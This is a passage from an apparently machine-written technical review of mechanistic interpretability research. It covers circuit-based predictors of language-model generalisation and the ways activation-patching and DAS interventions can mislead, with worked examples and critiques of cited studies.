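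The next step was to find the weights of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for each set of questions. If $L$ is the model's loss on the questions for ability $a$, the importance of a weight $\theta_j$ is

$$I_j^a = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}\,\theta_j\right|,$$

which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. Kim and colleagues set the top 1.024% of the MLP weights to zero and reran ten standard benchmarks. With $P$ as the original score, $P^a$ as the score after this ablation and $P^{\text{chance}}$ as the score from guessing, they calculated

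$$\text{AIS}^a = \frac{P - P^a}{P - P^{\text{chance}}}.$$

This Ability Impact Score is the share of the model's above-chance performance that the ablation removes.

Every benchmark depended on several abilities. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended most on the weights for temporal and commonsense reasoning and only modestly on those for deduction. Two Python programming benchmarks depended on the widest range of abilities. Removing some abilities raised LogiQA scores by 1 to 2 percentage points. Kim and colleagues interpret this as the removal of a distraction, but a change that small may be noise.

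These conclusions assume that the weights for an ability really are specific to it, and some of the study's own numbers give reason to doubt this. The table shows the effect of two ablations on a benchmark of maths word problems and one of general-knowledge questions, with the impact scores calculated from the reported accuracies in brackets:

| Weights set to zero | GSM8K (maths) | NQ-Open (general knowledge) |
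|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 17.9% |
| Contextual recall | 73.5% (0.05) | 12.0% (0.33) |
| Quantitative reasoning | 74.2% (0.04) | 13.6% (0.24) |

Removing the weights for quantitative reasoning had six times as much impact on general knowledge as on maths. Perhaps the model needs those weights to answer any question, or perhaps almost any damage lowers its performance on NQ-Open, which it could barely do already. Setting the same number of randomly chosen weights to zero would show how much of each score is specific to the ability. The experts' agreement doesn't help here, because it validates only the questions.

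Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen and Mistral models of similar size and compared the profiles with a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. The average was 0.64, and they treated any score above 0.5 as a sign of broad agreement. But 0.5 is a low threshold, because two lists of ten random numbers between 0 and 1, each rescaled to add up to 1, would typically score above 0.7. The profiles may therefore describe how particular models handle a benchmark more than what the benchmark requires.

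## What a mechanistic score predicts that accuracy does not

If researchers know how a model reaches its answers, they should be able to predict where it will fail. A practical test of any mechanistic score is therefore whether it predicts behaviour on new inputs better than signals that are easier to obtain. These include accuracy on similar inputs, the model's confidence, and a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. Measuring confidence takes only an ordinary run and access to the output probabilities. Interventions need access to activations, extra computation and often a hypothesis about the mechanism, so a score that predicts behaviour only as well as confidence does has little value as a forecast.

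### From digits to words

Many models that can solve "44 + 22" fail on "forty-four plus twenty-two". In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's internals could predict these failures. They tested 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 problems that add or subtract two or three numbers. Each problem appeared in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian, and all 13 models followed this order.

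To find the parts of each model that mattered, they used attribution patching, the gradient-based approximation to interchange interventions. They paired each prompt $x$, such as "44 + 22 =", with a version $x'$ that had its signs flipped, "44 − 22 =". If $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$ are the answers that the model itself gives to these two prompts, its preference between them on any prompt $z$ is

$$m(z) = \log P(\hat y \mid z) - \log P(\hat y' \mid z).$$

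A unit's attribution score estimates how far restoring its original activation would move this preference back towards $\hat y$. The units here are single neurons in the MLP layers, read at the last position of the prompt. Using the model's own answers makes sense because most of its Italian answers are wrong. A score based on the correct answers would find units that could produce those answers but that the model may not be using.

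The numeric circuit consists of the top 1% of units on problems in digits. This is a looser use of "circuit" than usual, since it identifies neurons but not what they compute. To compare it with the circuit for another format, de Varda and colleagues divided the number of units the two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average overlap was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, and the order was the same in every model. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.005, so the overlap is well above chance, but even the English circuit shares only about a quarter of the numeric circuit's units.

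Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate. Across the 13 models, the correlation between overlap and accuracy was 0.75 in English, 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian, though the Italian figure was not statistically significant. These estimates are rough because there are only 13 models, and several are different sizes from one family. A 95% interval for the English correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.9. The correlations also don't adjust for size, and larger models might have more overlap and know more Spanish for unrelated reasons.

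Comparing problems within one model avoids this difficulty. For each problem written in words, the researchers added up the attribution scores of the units in the numeric circuit and called the sum the loading. Problems that a model solved had higher loadings than those it failed, in every combination of model and format with at least 30 correct answers. Loading and correctness had a significant positive correlation in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian, with median correlations of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29.

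Attribution patching is only an approximation, so the exact interventions were also run on all 13 models. Each intervention copied the numeric circuit's activations from an original prompt into the run on its sign-flipped partner, to measure how much of the original preference this restored. It restored more on problems the model solved. This correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and much stronger than the correlation for random units.

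The model almost always gets a problem wrong when the problem barely engages the numeric circuit. Strong engagement makes a correct answer more likely, but the model still often fails, presumably because it can do the arithmetic properly and still misread a number word or garble the answer. For someone deciding whether to rely on a model, the score is therefore more useful for predicting failure than for confirming that the model will succeed.

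The circuit also has to be built from problems that the model can solve. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit built from solved numeric problems predicted correctness on problems written in words, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.38. A circuit built from failed numeric problems had correlations of −0.05 to 0.11, though noise may account for part of the difference, since it was built from 400 problems rather than 1,600. Digits mattered only because they made the problems easier for the model. When de Varda and colleagues balanced the samples so that the model solved 80% of the problems in each format, the circuit for any format predicted correctness in every other.

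### Entropy was the better single predictor

De Varda and colleagues then compared loading with four cheaper predictors in Llama-3.1-8B. Two were probes, trained on 2,000 separate problems in digits to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The other two were the average log-probability of the model's answer and the entropy of its next-token probabilities just before it answers. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. With all five predictors in one regression, loading and entropy explained these shares of the variation in correctness:

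| Format | Circuit loading | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Loading did at least as well as both probes and needed no labelled answers. But the probes were trained only on problems in digits, and a probe trained on even a few hundred labelled problems in words might do better. Loading also stayed significant with the other four predictors included, so it adds information that entropy does not provide. Still, an evaluator who can use only one of the two should use entropy, which needs a single ordinary run, with no second prompt or gradients. This comparison covers only one model, but it is the most direct test so far of whether a circuit score is worth computing for this purpose.

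### Checking whether the usual mechanism is at work

A list of neurons is a crude description of a mechanism. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) start from a high-level causal model instead and check whether a trained model still follows it on unfamiliar prompts. Their main method is called counterfactual simulation. On the task of completing a sentence about Mary and John, it works like this:

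1. Collect ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly. Use distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the part of the activation that holds the key variable, which here is whether the answer is the first name or the second.
2. Run the model on an unfamiliar prompt and save that part of its activation.
3. Insert the saved part into runs on several of the ordinary prompts. If it stands for "first", the model should now answer each of them with the first name.
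4. Predict that the answer to the unfamiliar prompt is correct if these insertions usually work.

The idea is that an answer is more likely to be right if the model reached it in the way that has worked before. The method needs no examples of wrong answers, which helps when failures are rare. In this task, the evaluator can take the variable's expected value from either the model's answer or the unfamiliar prompt. If it comes from the prompt, the evaluator already has a rule that gives the right answer and has little need to predict whether the model's answer is right. The results on knowledge tasks are therefore better evidence of the method's practical use.

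A second method, value probing, trains a linear classifier to predict the variable's value from the same part of the activation. It then uses the classifier's confidence as the forecast. This method doesn't need the extra runs, but it was usually less accurate.

Huang and colleagues tried to predict which of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers were correct on five tasks. One was the task with names. In the other four, the model had to judge whether a price lies in a given range, name the country a city is in, answer MMLU exam questions, and follow an instruction to pretend not to know Harry Potter. They changed each task in two ways that shouldn't affect the answer, making ten unfamiliar settings. The scores below are AUC-ROC, the chance that a method rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

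| Task and change | Confidence (best version) | Probe at end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names, written in Chinese | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, examples all from one country | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, extra misleading option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, reworded question | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage grew as the prompts became less familiar. In the task with cities, an ordinary prompt gives one example before the question, but for this test the researchers gave two from the same country. With two Vietnamese cities, accuracy was 89%, compared with 90% on ordinary prompts, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93. With two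 cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the score for confidence fell to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93.

These comparisons mix two differences, because counterfactual simulation uses a causal part of the activation and also uses it in a new way. Huang and colleagues separated the two by training the same kind of probe on different parts of the activation. Averaged over the ten settings, probes on the causal variables scored 0.78 and probes on the remaining, non-causal part scored 0.68. The causal probes did worse in three settings, two of them by very little, but this is still good evidence that using the causal variables helps even an ordinary probe.

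Sites with higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally predicted correctness better, but this relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some sites in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model easily computes the variables at these sites whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. To forecast failures, an evaluator needs a variable that the model sometimes gets wrong.

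The method works best when researchers already understand the task. MMLU's questions share little beyond their multiple-choice format, so the causal model covers only how the language model selects an option. Huang and colleagues conclude that causal methods do not beat confidence there. On ordinary MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.79 and confidence scored 0.81. Counterfactual simulation also takes far more compute, since every insertion needs its own run. The researchers deliberately chose changes that made the model less accurate. Good forecasts matter most in those cases, but confidence is also likely to perform worst in them.

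The two studies seem to disagree about how well confidence works on unfamiliar inputs, perhaps partly because they measured it differently. Huang and colleagues used the log-probabilities of output tokens, while de Varda and colleagues also tried entropy and found it the strongest of their low-compute predictors. Counterfactual simulation might have a smaller lead over a better low-compute predictor, since entropy wasn't among the methods it beat.

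### Two ways of tracking a shuffle

Both studies so far predict single answers. Interventions might also distinguish two models that do equally well now but will fail at different points on harder inputs. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained Transformers to track three or five objects through a series of shuffles and give the order after each one. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M and used sequences of 100 shuffles.

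The researchers considered four algorithms and predicted how interventions would affect a model using each one. They found no evidence of a model working through the sequence one step per layer, or processing it all at once in a fixed number of layers. The models learned one of the other two algorithms.

The associative algorithm combines neighbouring reshufflings, then combines the results, and so on. If $a_t$ is the reshuffling at position $t$ and $h_{t,\ell}$ is what the model stores there after layer $\ell$, then

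$$h_{t,\ell} = h_{t-2^{\ell-1},\,\ell-1}\;h_{t,\,\ell-1} = a_{t-2^{\ell}+1}\cdots a_t.$$

The stretch that each position covers doubles with every layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 reshufflings.

Any reshuffling is equivalent to a series of swaps between two objects. In the parity-associative algorithm, the model's early layers compute whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders. With three objects, that leaves three of the six. The model then narrows down the remaining orders by combining neighbouring reshufflings.

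To tell the algorithms apart, Li and colleagues changed the first reshuffling in a sequence, which changes the final order. Then, one layer at a time, they restored the original activations at every position from the start up to a cutoff. Under the associative algorithm, information about the first reshuffling spreads to later positions through the layers, so the restored stretch has to double in length with each layer to bring back the original answer. Some models matched this pattern. In others, restoring the activations in a middle region of layers and positions only partly brought back the original answer.

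Separating the inputs by parity explained the partial recovery. When the changed reshuffling left the final parity the same, the second group of models behaved like the first. When it flipped the parity, restoring part of the sequence after the early layers gave answers with the wrong parity, because these models had already computed parity from the corrupted input. Probes sorted the models into the same two groups. Models whose training differed only in data order could end up in different groups.

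Both kinds of model answered perfectly up to roughly the length they had trained on, so accuracy at that length would not have shown how they failed on longer sequences. Both failed abruptly, but the associative models generally stayed accurate at greater lengths. In the parity-associative models, parity stayed accurate beyond the length at which the full order failed, so the weak point was the second stage, not the parity shortcut.

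Accuracy on longer sequences would have distinguished the two types of model, and a short program can generate as many such sequences as needed. Li and colleagues also found a behavioural sign of the mechanism early in training. Parity-associative models learned to get the parity right before the order, while associative models learned both together. From then on, the researchers classified models by how they generalised after 10,000 training steps instead of by intervention. The later experiments show, for instance, that training on parity first steers models towards the parity-associative type. But because the models were labelled by how they generalised, these experiments can't count as independent evidence that mechanism predicts generalisation. Li and colleagues also caution that their intervention patterns are "necessary, but not sufficient" for each algorithm.

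The interventions did explain why the models fail, which the lengths at which they fail could not have done alone.

### Does the model reuse its circuit?

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) proposes a score that doesn't require a description of the mechanism. If a model has learned a general procedure, it should use the same connections on every version of a task. For a connection $e$ in model $M$, Sun defines its importance as

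$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big],$$

where $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model with that connection ablated and $L$ measures performance on input $x$ with correct answer $y$. The connections are then ranked by importance for each subtask, and circuit stability is the average correlation between the rankings.

Sun tried this on addition in the two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2b, using 64 subtasks, one for each combination of one to eight digits in the two numbers. The rankings differed depending on whether the longer number came first or second, although the model should treat the two orders much alike because $a+b$ equals $b+a$. Accuracy also differed between the two orders, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

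A second experiment, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model phi-1.5, shows why the score is hard to use alone. The task was to evaluate expressions like "not (not True)". When "not" is the only operator, parentheses can't change the answer, but adding them changed which connections mattered, and performance dropped by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer. The important connections differed there too, but performance held steady. Because low stability can accompany either result, the evaluator has to know beforehand whether two subtasks should share a procedure.

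Asking two larger models to write out their reasoning on questions about sports raised both stability and accuracy. However, Sun divided these questions at random, and acknowledges that this measures how much the importance estimates vary between samples more than consistency across real subtasks. In the addition experiments, Sun measured circuits and accuracy on the same subtasks, which can explain known failures but doesn't predict new ones. Accuracy on seven-digit sums would probably also predict accuracy on eight-digit ones quite well.

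### Mechanistic in name

Some benchmarks called mechanistic don't use interventions. One example is *A Predictive Mechanistic Benchmark for Language Modeling in Transformers and State-Space Models* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, which presents 28 synthetic tasks that test retrieval, aggregation and combinations of the two. The suite takes less than one GPU-hour to run, and its ranking of architectures correlates with their later loss on ordinary text. If an intervention-based score could predict later loss with as little compute, that would be a strong argument for using it.

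The score, however, appears to be behavioural. Ghods, Tiruppali Kalidoss and Hazan evidently describe the same project in *Mechanistic Capability Probes as a Cheap Screen for Sequence-Mixer Architectures*, since both works introduce an architecture called Hydra, which runs attention, Mamba and a third component side by side in each layer. They call their tasks a "cheap behavioral screen" and score each architecture by its accuracy. "Mechanistic" here means that each task isolates one ability, not that anyone changed an activation.

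The forecast rests on very little data. Across four architectures with 150 million parameters, higher accuracy on the tasks went with lower loss, with a rank correlation of −0.80. Only one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order, but a random ranking of four would do at least as well one time in six. The ordinary correlation was stronger, at −0.97, but it comes from the same four points. At a billion parameters, Ghods and colleagues tested only two architectures, which kept their order.

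Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) built *Tasklets*, a recent suite of this kind, because earlier studies chose, worded and scored their synthetic tasks so differently that their results were hard to compare. These suites are meant to help researchers decide which design to train at scale, before there is a large model to intervene on. Behavioural scores may be enough for this decision, and none of the intervention studies above tried to predict how a design would perform at scale.

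### Whether the mechanism causes the success

Even when a mechanistic score predicts accuracy well, the mechanism may not be what causes the accuracy. A model that has read much more arithmetic in English than in Italian could develop a larger shared circuit for English and also be better at it, without the first causing the second. De Varda and colleagues' exact interventions show that the numeric circuit affects which answer a model prefers on a given problem, but not that engaging it more strongly would turn wrong answers into right ones. Bick and colleagues came closer to such evidence when they put two attention heads back into an imitation of Llama and recovered half of its lost MMLU score, but they had the original model to take the heads from.

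The range of tasks is also narrow. Nearly all the tasks have answers that a simple program can check. Only Sun tested the effect of prompting a model to write out its reasoning, which is how current models handle most hard problems.

The Associative Treecall results are a clear counterexample. As a group, models that used induction, the intended mechanism, generalised no better than models that used direct retrieval. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues or de Varda and colleagues, whose forecasts rest on a different assumption. They check whether a model is still doing what worked for it on familiar inputs, which assumes only that a method with a good record will probably keep working. Predicting that induction will generalise better assumes that the intended solution is the best one available, and H3 did well on new pairs without induction. A mechanistic forecast is therefore better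 justified when it compares a model with its own successes than with its designers' expectations.

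## How an intervention can give a false verdict

The comparisons and forecasts described so far are only as good as the interventions behind them. An intervention can make an idle component look important or an essential one look idle, and researchers have documented several ways this happens. Much of the evidence comes from how GPT-2 small does indirect object identification, the task in which a sentence names Mary and John, repeats "John" as the giver, and should end with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues (not the group that studied in-context learning) traced a circuit of attention heads for it. Four kinds of head from that circuit matter here:

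- Duplicate-token heads register that "John" appears twice.
- S-inhibition heads steer later heads away from the repeated name.
- Name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Negative name movers lower the right name's score.

### Noise, swaps and scores

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues argued that GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, in its early-middle MLP layers. They added random noise to the vectors for the landmark, then restored several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda reran this test, restoring a window of five layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, but when they swapped in another landmark instead, the peak no longer stood out. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped landmark. Restoring layers together exaggerated the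 peak further. With noise and a five-layer window, it was 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone.

Adding noise seems to disrupt the process the test is meant to measure. On ordinary prompts about Mary and John, the name movers give 58% of their attention to the right name. When the names are swapped, they behave the same way with the names' roles reversed. When noise is added, they give 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered all of the lost logit difference in the swapped run (a normalised score of 1.04) but only about half in the noisy one (0.49). One duplicate-token head that helps on clean prompts appeared to harm performance under noise. A reversed sign like this is a good reason to distrust the corruption.

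Zhang and Nanda prefer swapping tokens to adding noise, but they don't dismiss results obtained with noise. Every head they found with noise belonged to the known circuit, and on some arithmetic tasks swaps gave a sharper peak than noise. The experiments on recall, shuffling and arithmetic in the earlier sections all changed tokens instead of adding noise, so this problem mostly affects older work.

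An intervention can also miss a component because of how its effect is scored. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names, the original answer's probability fell to 0.03, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03. Their threshold for calling a head harmful was a drop of about 0.027. One of the two negative name movers lowered the probability by 0.022 and was missed. Scoring by logit difference, which has no such floor, detected both heads. The recall experiments also scored probabilities, and the right answer's probability in the corrupted run was only about 5%. They could locate components that restore the answer, but were poorly suited to finding any that work against it.

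Scores that only count right answers are also poor at finding components, because they don't measure effects too small to change the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda consider them safer for confirming a finished circuit, where all reasonable scores should give the same verdict.

Which token is corrupted matters as much as the type of corruption. Changing the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers, the heads that produce the answer, while changing both names in the opening clause revealed all three with almost every method. The best check is to repeat the test with several corruptions and scores, and to treat a component's role as a hypothesis if the component appears under only one of them.

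### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

To test a whole circuit, researchers usually replace everything outside it and measure its faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit still reproduces the model's output. Kevin Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for indirect object identification recovered 87% of the model's logit difference.

That figure depends on how they replaced the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven influential studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed, for example, in whether they replaced whole components or single connections, and in what they put in their place. Miller and colleagues then rescored the circuit under several procedures:

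| Change to the original procedure | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace connections instead of whole heads | substantially higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use activations from another prompt (resampling) instead of averages | lower |
| Replace activations at every token position | lower |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | substantially higher |

The last change involves only arithmetic. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. If we average first, the circuit recovers 2.0 out of 2.25, or 89%. If we compute percentages first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 138%. A prompt on which the model is nearly undecided can dominate the second calculation. In the real data, some prompts gave percentages in the tens of thousands.

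A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does, not that the circuit is especially good. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a circuit can get a high score by leaving out components that work against the answer, even if it also misses half of those that help. An average near 100% can also mislead, because it may combine prompts on which the circuit overshoots with others on which it fails. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between prompts, both for this circuit and for one that completes Python documentation. Publishing the spread along with the average would reveal the problem.

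Some of the disagreement arises because the correct circuit depends on what replaces the original signal. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny Transformer whose weights encode a known program that outputs the share of x's among the letters so far. One of its connections carries only the position of each letter. Replacing that connection's signal with zeros destroys the information, so the correct circuit must include the connection. Resampling leaves the information intact, because the positions are the same in every input, so the correct circuit can omit it. Earlier researchers had searched with resampling but checked the results against the circuit that is correct for zeros, and their three automatic methods seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

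This also suggests that researchers can defend a faithfulness score by choosing a replacement that suits their question. To study how GPT-2 decides that a name should come next, they can replace activations with zeros. If they only want to know how it chooses between two names, they can use averages, which preserve whatever the prompts have in common. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit is only "optimal" relative to a stated set of prompts, replacement and score. That is reasonable if researchers choose the replacement for this reason, but not if they pick whichever one gives the best score.

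### States the model never reaches on its own

Swapping activations between real prompts avoids the worst effects of noise, but it can still produce unnatural ones. Suppose all the activations for some category lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that making every possible swap of this kind will produce some activations outside the region that natural ones occupy, unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

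They also measured the problem in trained models, using three common methods. One adds the average difference between two categories, one reconstructs activations from a learned dictionary of features, and the third is distributed alignment search (DAS). All three produced activations that were further from the natural ones than natural activations are from each other. This concern also applies to the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku that changed "Austin" to "Sacramento", because it set features to negative multiples of their usual values.

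An unnatural activation matters if it produces the expected answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which this happens. It receives four numbers $h_1$ to $h_4$ and computes three units:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

If the units add up to more than 0, the network answers A, and otherwise B. Each category has two natural activations. The average difference between the categories is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the intervention adds this to B's activations to turn them into A's:

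| Activation | $h$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, natural | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, natural | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, natural | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, natural | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both interventions work, but the first succeeds only through $u_3$, a unit that is inactive on every natural input. Its success therefore doesn't confirm that the difference vector captures what makes an input an A. We would miss this if we looked only at the answer, but we could detect it by recording which units become active.

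A second check is to move the altered activation to the nearest point between A's natural activations and see whether the effect remains. In this network it disappears, which Grant and colleagues take as confirmation that the original effect came from leaving the natural region. This check is less convincing than the first. The nearest point is the average of A's two activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network never produces either. The network classifies this point as B, so even an intervention that landed exactly on A's average would fail the check.

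An altered activation can also look harmless in one context and cause abnormal behavior in another. Grant and colleagues added a third answer, C, and a context signal to the network. With the signal at 0.9, the network doesn't choose C on natural inputs, but it does after the first intervention in the table. Testing an intervention in several contexts can reveal such effects, though it's impossible to test every context.

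Not every unnatural activation is a problem. The later layers may not use the part that changed, or may use only a number's sign. Grant and colleagues therefore think that whether an unnatural activation does harm depends on the claim being tested. A change that doesn't affect the later layers' combined output can't undermine a claim about that output, but it could undermine a claim about a single step within those layers. Grant and colleagues admit that they have no general rule for telling harmful changes from harmless ones.

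They offer a way to reduce the risk. DAS normally learns a rotation that gives the predicted answers. They added a penalty for the distance between each altered activation and the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In an experiment on a seven-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). On a synthetic task, training with the penalty alone cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The rotation also worked better on categories left out of training. They acknowledge, however, that a small divergence can still activate a hidden route.

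### Other components take over

Removing an important component may have little effect if another one compensates. Heimersheim and Nanda describe how, in indirect object identification, backup heads that normally contribute little start copying the name when researchers disable a name mover. Tom McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect in 2023, and other researchers call it self-repair.

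They measured compensation of about 70%. If a head normally adds 2 points to the logit difference, removing it would lower the total by only 0.6, because backup heads add 1.4. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the remaining 30% large enough to notice in most cases. That is reasonable for a head with a large effect, but a weaker head could easily fall below the threshold for inclusion in the circuit. The 70% figure also comes from one study, and there is no reason to expect the same rate in every model or task. Self-repair may be one reason why disabling a single attention head did much less harm in Bick and colleagues' full Llama than in their pruned version.

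Disabling a head and its backups together reveals a contribution that disabling each one separately can miss. Restoring one head at a time in a corrupted run also reveals it, if each head can perform the function alone. A third option is path patching from the head directly to the output. The backup heads still receive their normal inputs, so they don't compensate for the change.

Testing every combination is impossible in a large model, so researchers usually measure components one by one and assume that the effects carry over when something else changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, examine this assumption. Let $y(a,b)$ be the logit difference when an early head has output $a$ and a later head has output $b$. With $a_0$ and $b_0$ as the normal outputs and $a_1$ and $b_1$ as the replacements, the change in the later head's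 effect is

$$\big[y(a_1,b_1) - y(a_1,b_0)\big] - \big[y(a_0,b_1) - y(a_0,b_0)\big].$$

Intervening on one head at a time gives only the second bracket. Replacing the early head's output alone doesn't give $y(a_1,b_0)$, because the later head recomputes its output from the changed input. To get the first bracket, the evaluator has to replace the early head's output and set the later head's output directly.

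Kadu and colleagues ran all four combinations for an S-inhibition head and a name mover. In the median run, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. A repeat on 24 new prompts also met the limits they had set in advance, so the usual assumption was safe for this connection.

That doesn't make it safe in general. Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory, and their comparison with control heads was inconclusive. They also held the name mover's output fixed, which removes its reaction to the change, and they didn't test for backup heads. In a separate analysis of 185 runs on three models, they calculated where an interaction between two components would show up if there were one. In 171 of the runs, the signal was more than ten times as strong when they changed both components as when they changed one at a time. Single interventions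 still provided some evidence about such interactions, but it was much weaker.

### A direction with a borrowed effect

Unlike self-repair, the next problem makes something unimportant look important. It arises when researchers change one direction within an activation instead of replacing the whole activation. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda demonstrate it with a network that simply copies its input $x$ to its output:

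$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + 1\cdot h_3.$$

Only the third unit carries the answer. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so that the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Replacing the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Now take the direction halfway between the first two units, $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$. The activations' components along it are 0.71 and 3.54, a difference of 2.83. The intervention adds this difference along $v$:

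$$(1,0,1) + 2.83\,v = (3,\ 2,\ 1), \qquad y = 2\times 2 + 1 = 5.$$

The output is again 5, although neither unit involved passes any information in a normal run. Replacing either unit alone would leave the output at 1. The first unit's value differs between the inputs, and the intervention moves part of that difference into the second unit, which can affect the output. DAS searches for directions that produce the predicted answer, so it can find a direction like this one and report success.

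A real Transformer has many dimensions in which this can happen. Inside each MLP of GPT-2 small, an activation has 3,072 numbers, which the next step reduces to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output. To test a direction, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of it that doesn't affect the output and repeat the intervention with what remains. If the intervention still has its effect, the direction probably carries the information when the model runs normally.

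They tried this with GPT-2 small, using DAS to find directions that encode whether the right name comes first or second. They searched inside an MLP that plays almost no part in the published circuit, and also in the running vector after the same layer. A fall of more than 100% in the logit difference means that the model now prefers the other name on average:

| What they replaced | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
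|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the running vector | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The first two rows are suspicious because replacing one direction had a large effect, but replacing the whole activation that contains it did not move the result the expected way. Removing the ignored part eliminated most of the effect in the MLP but left nearly all of it in the running vector. Makelov and colleagues therefore do not reject DAS. They recommend looking for directions in the running vectors and checking them against what researchers already know about the circuit.

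Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the main developers of DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object to the word "illusion" because the intervention reveals a real fact about how the network represents information. They also argue that the test can reject a direction that everyone agrees is faithful. In the copying network, that direction is the third unit, (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that does not affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Intervening with this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the faithful direction seems to fail the test.

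The figure of 1.8 depends on the length of the remaining vector. An intervention on a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. After rescaling, the intervention gives

$$(1,0,1) + (0,\ 1.6,\ 0.8) = (1,\ 1.6,\ 1.8), \qquad y = 3.2 + 1.8 = 5,$$

and the faithful direction passes. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the failure worse, but this calculation gives the opposite result. It doesn't vindicate the test either. Removing the ignored part from the misleading direction leaves a vector that points the same way, so that direction passes too. The output of this network depends on only one direction, and any other direction reduces to it. The example is too small to show whether the test works in a real MLP.

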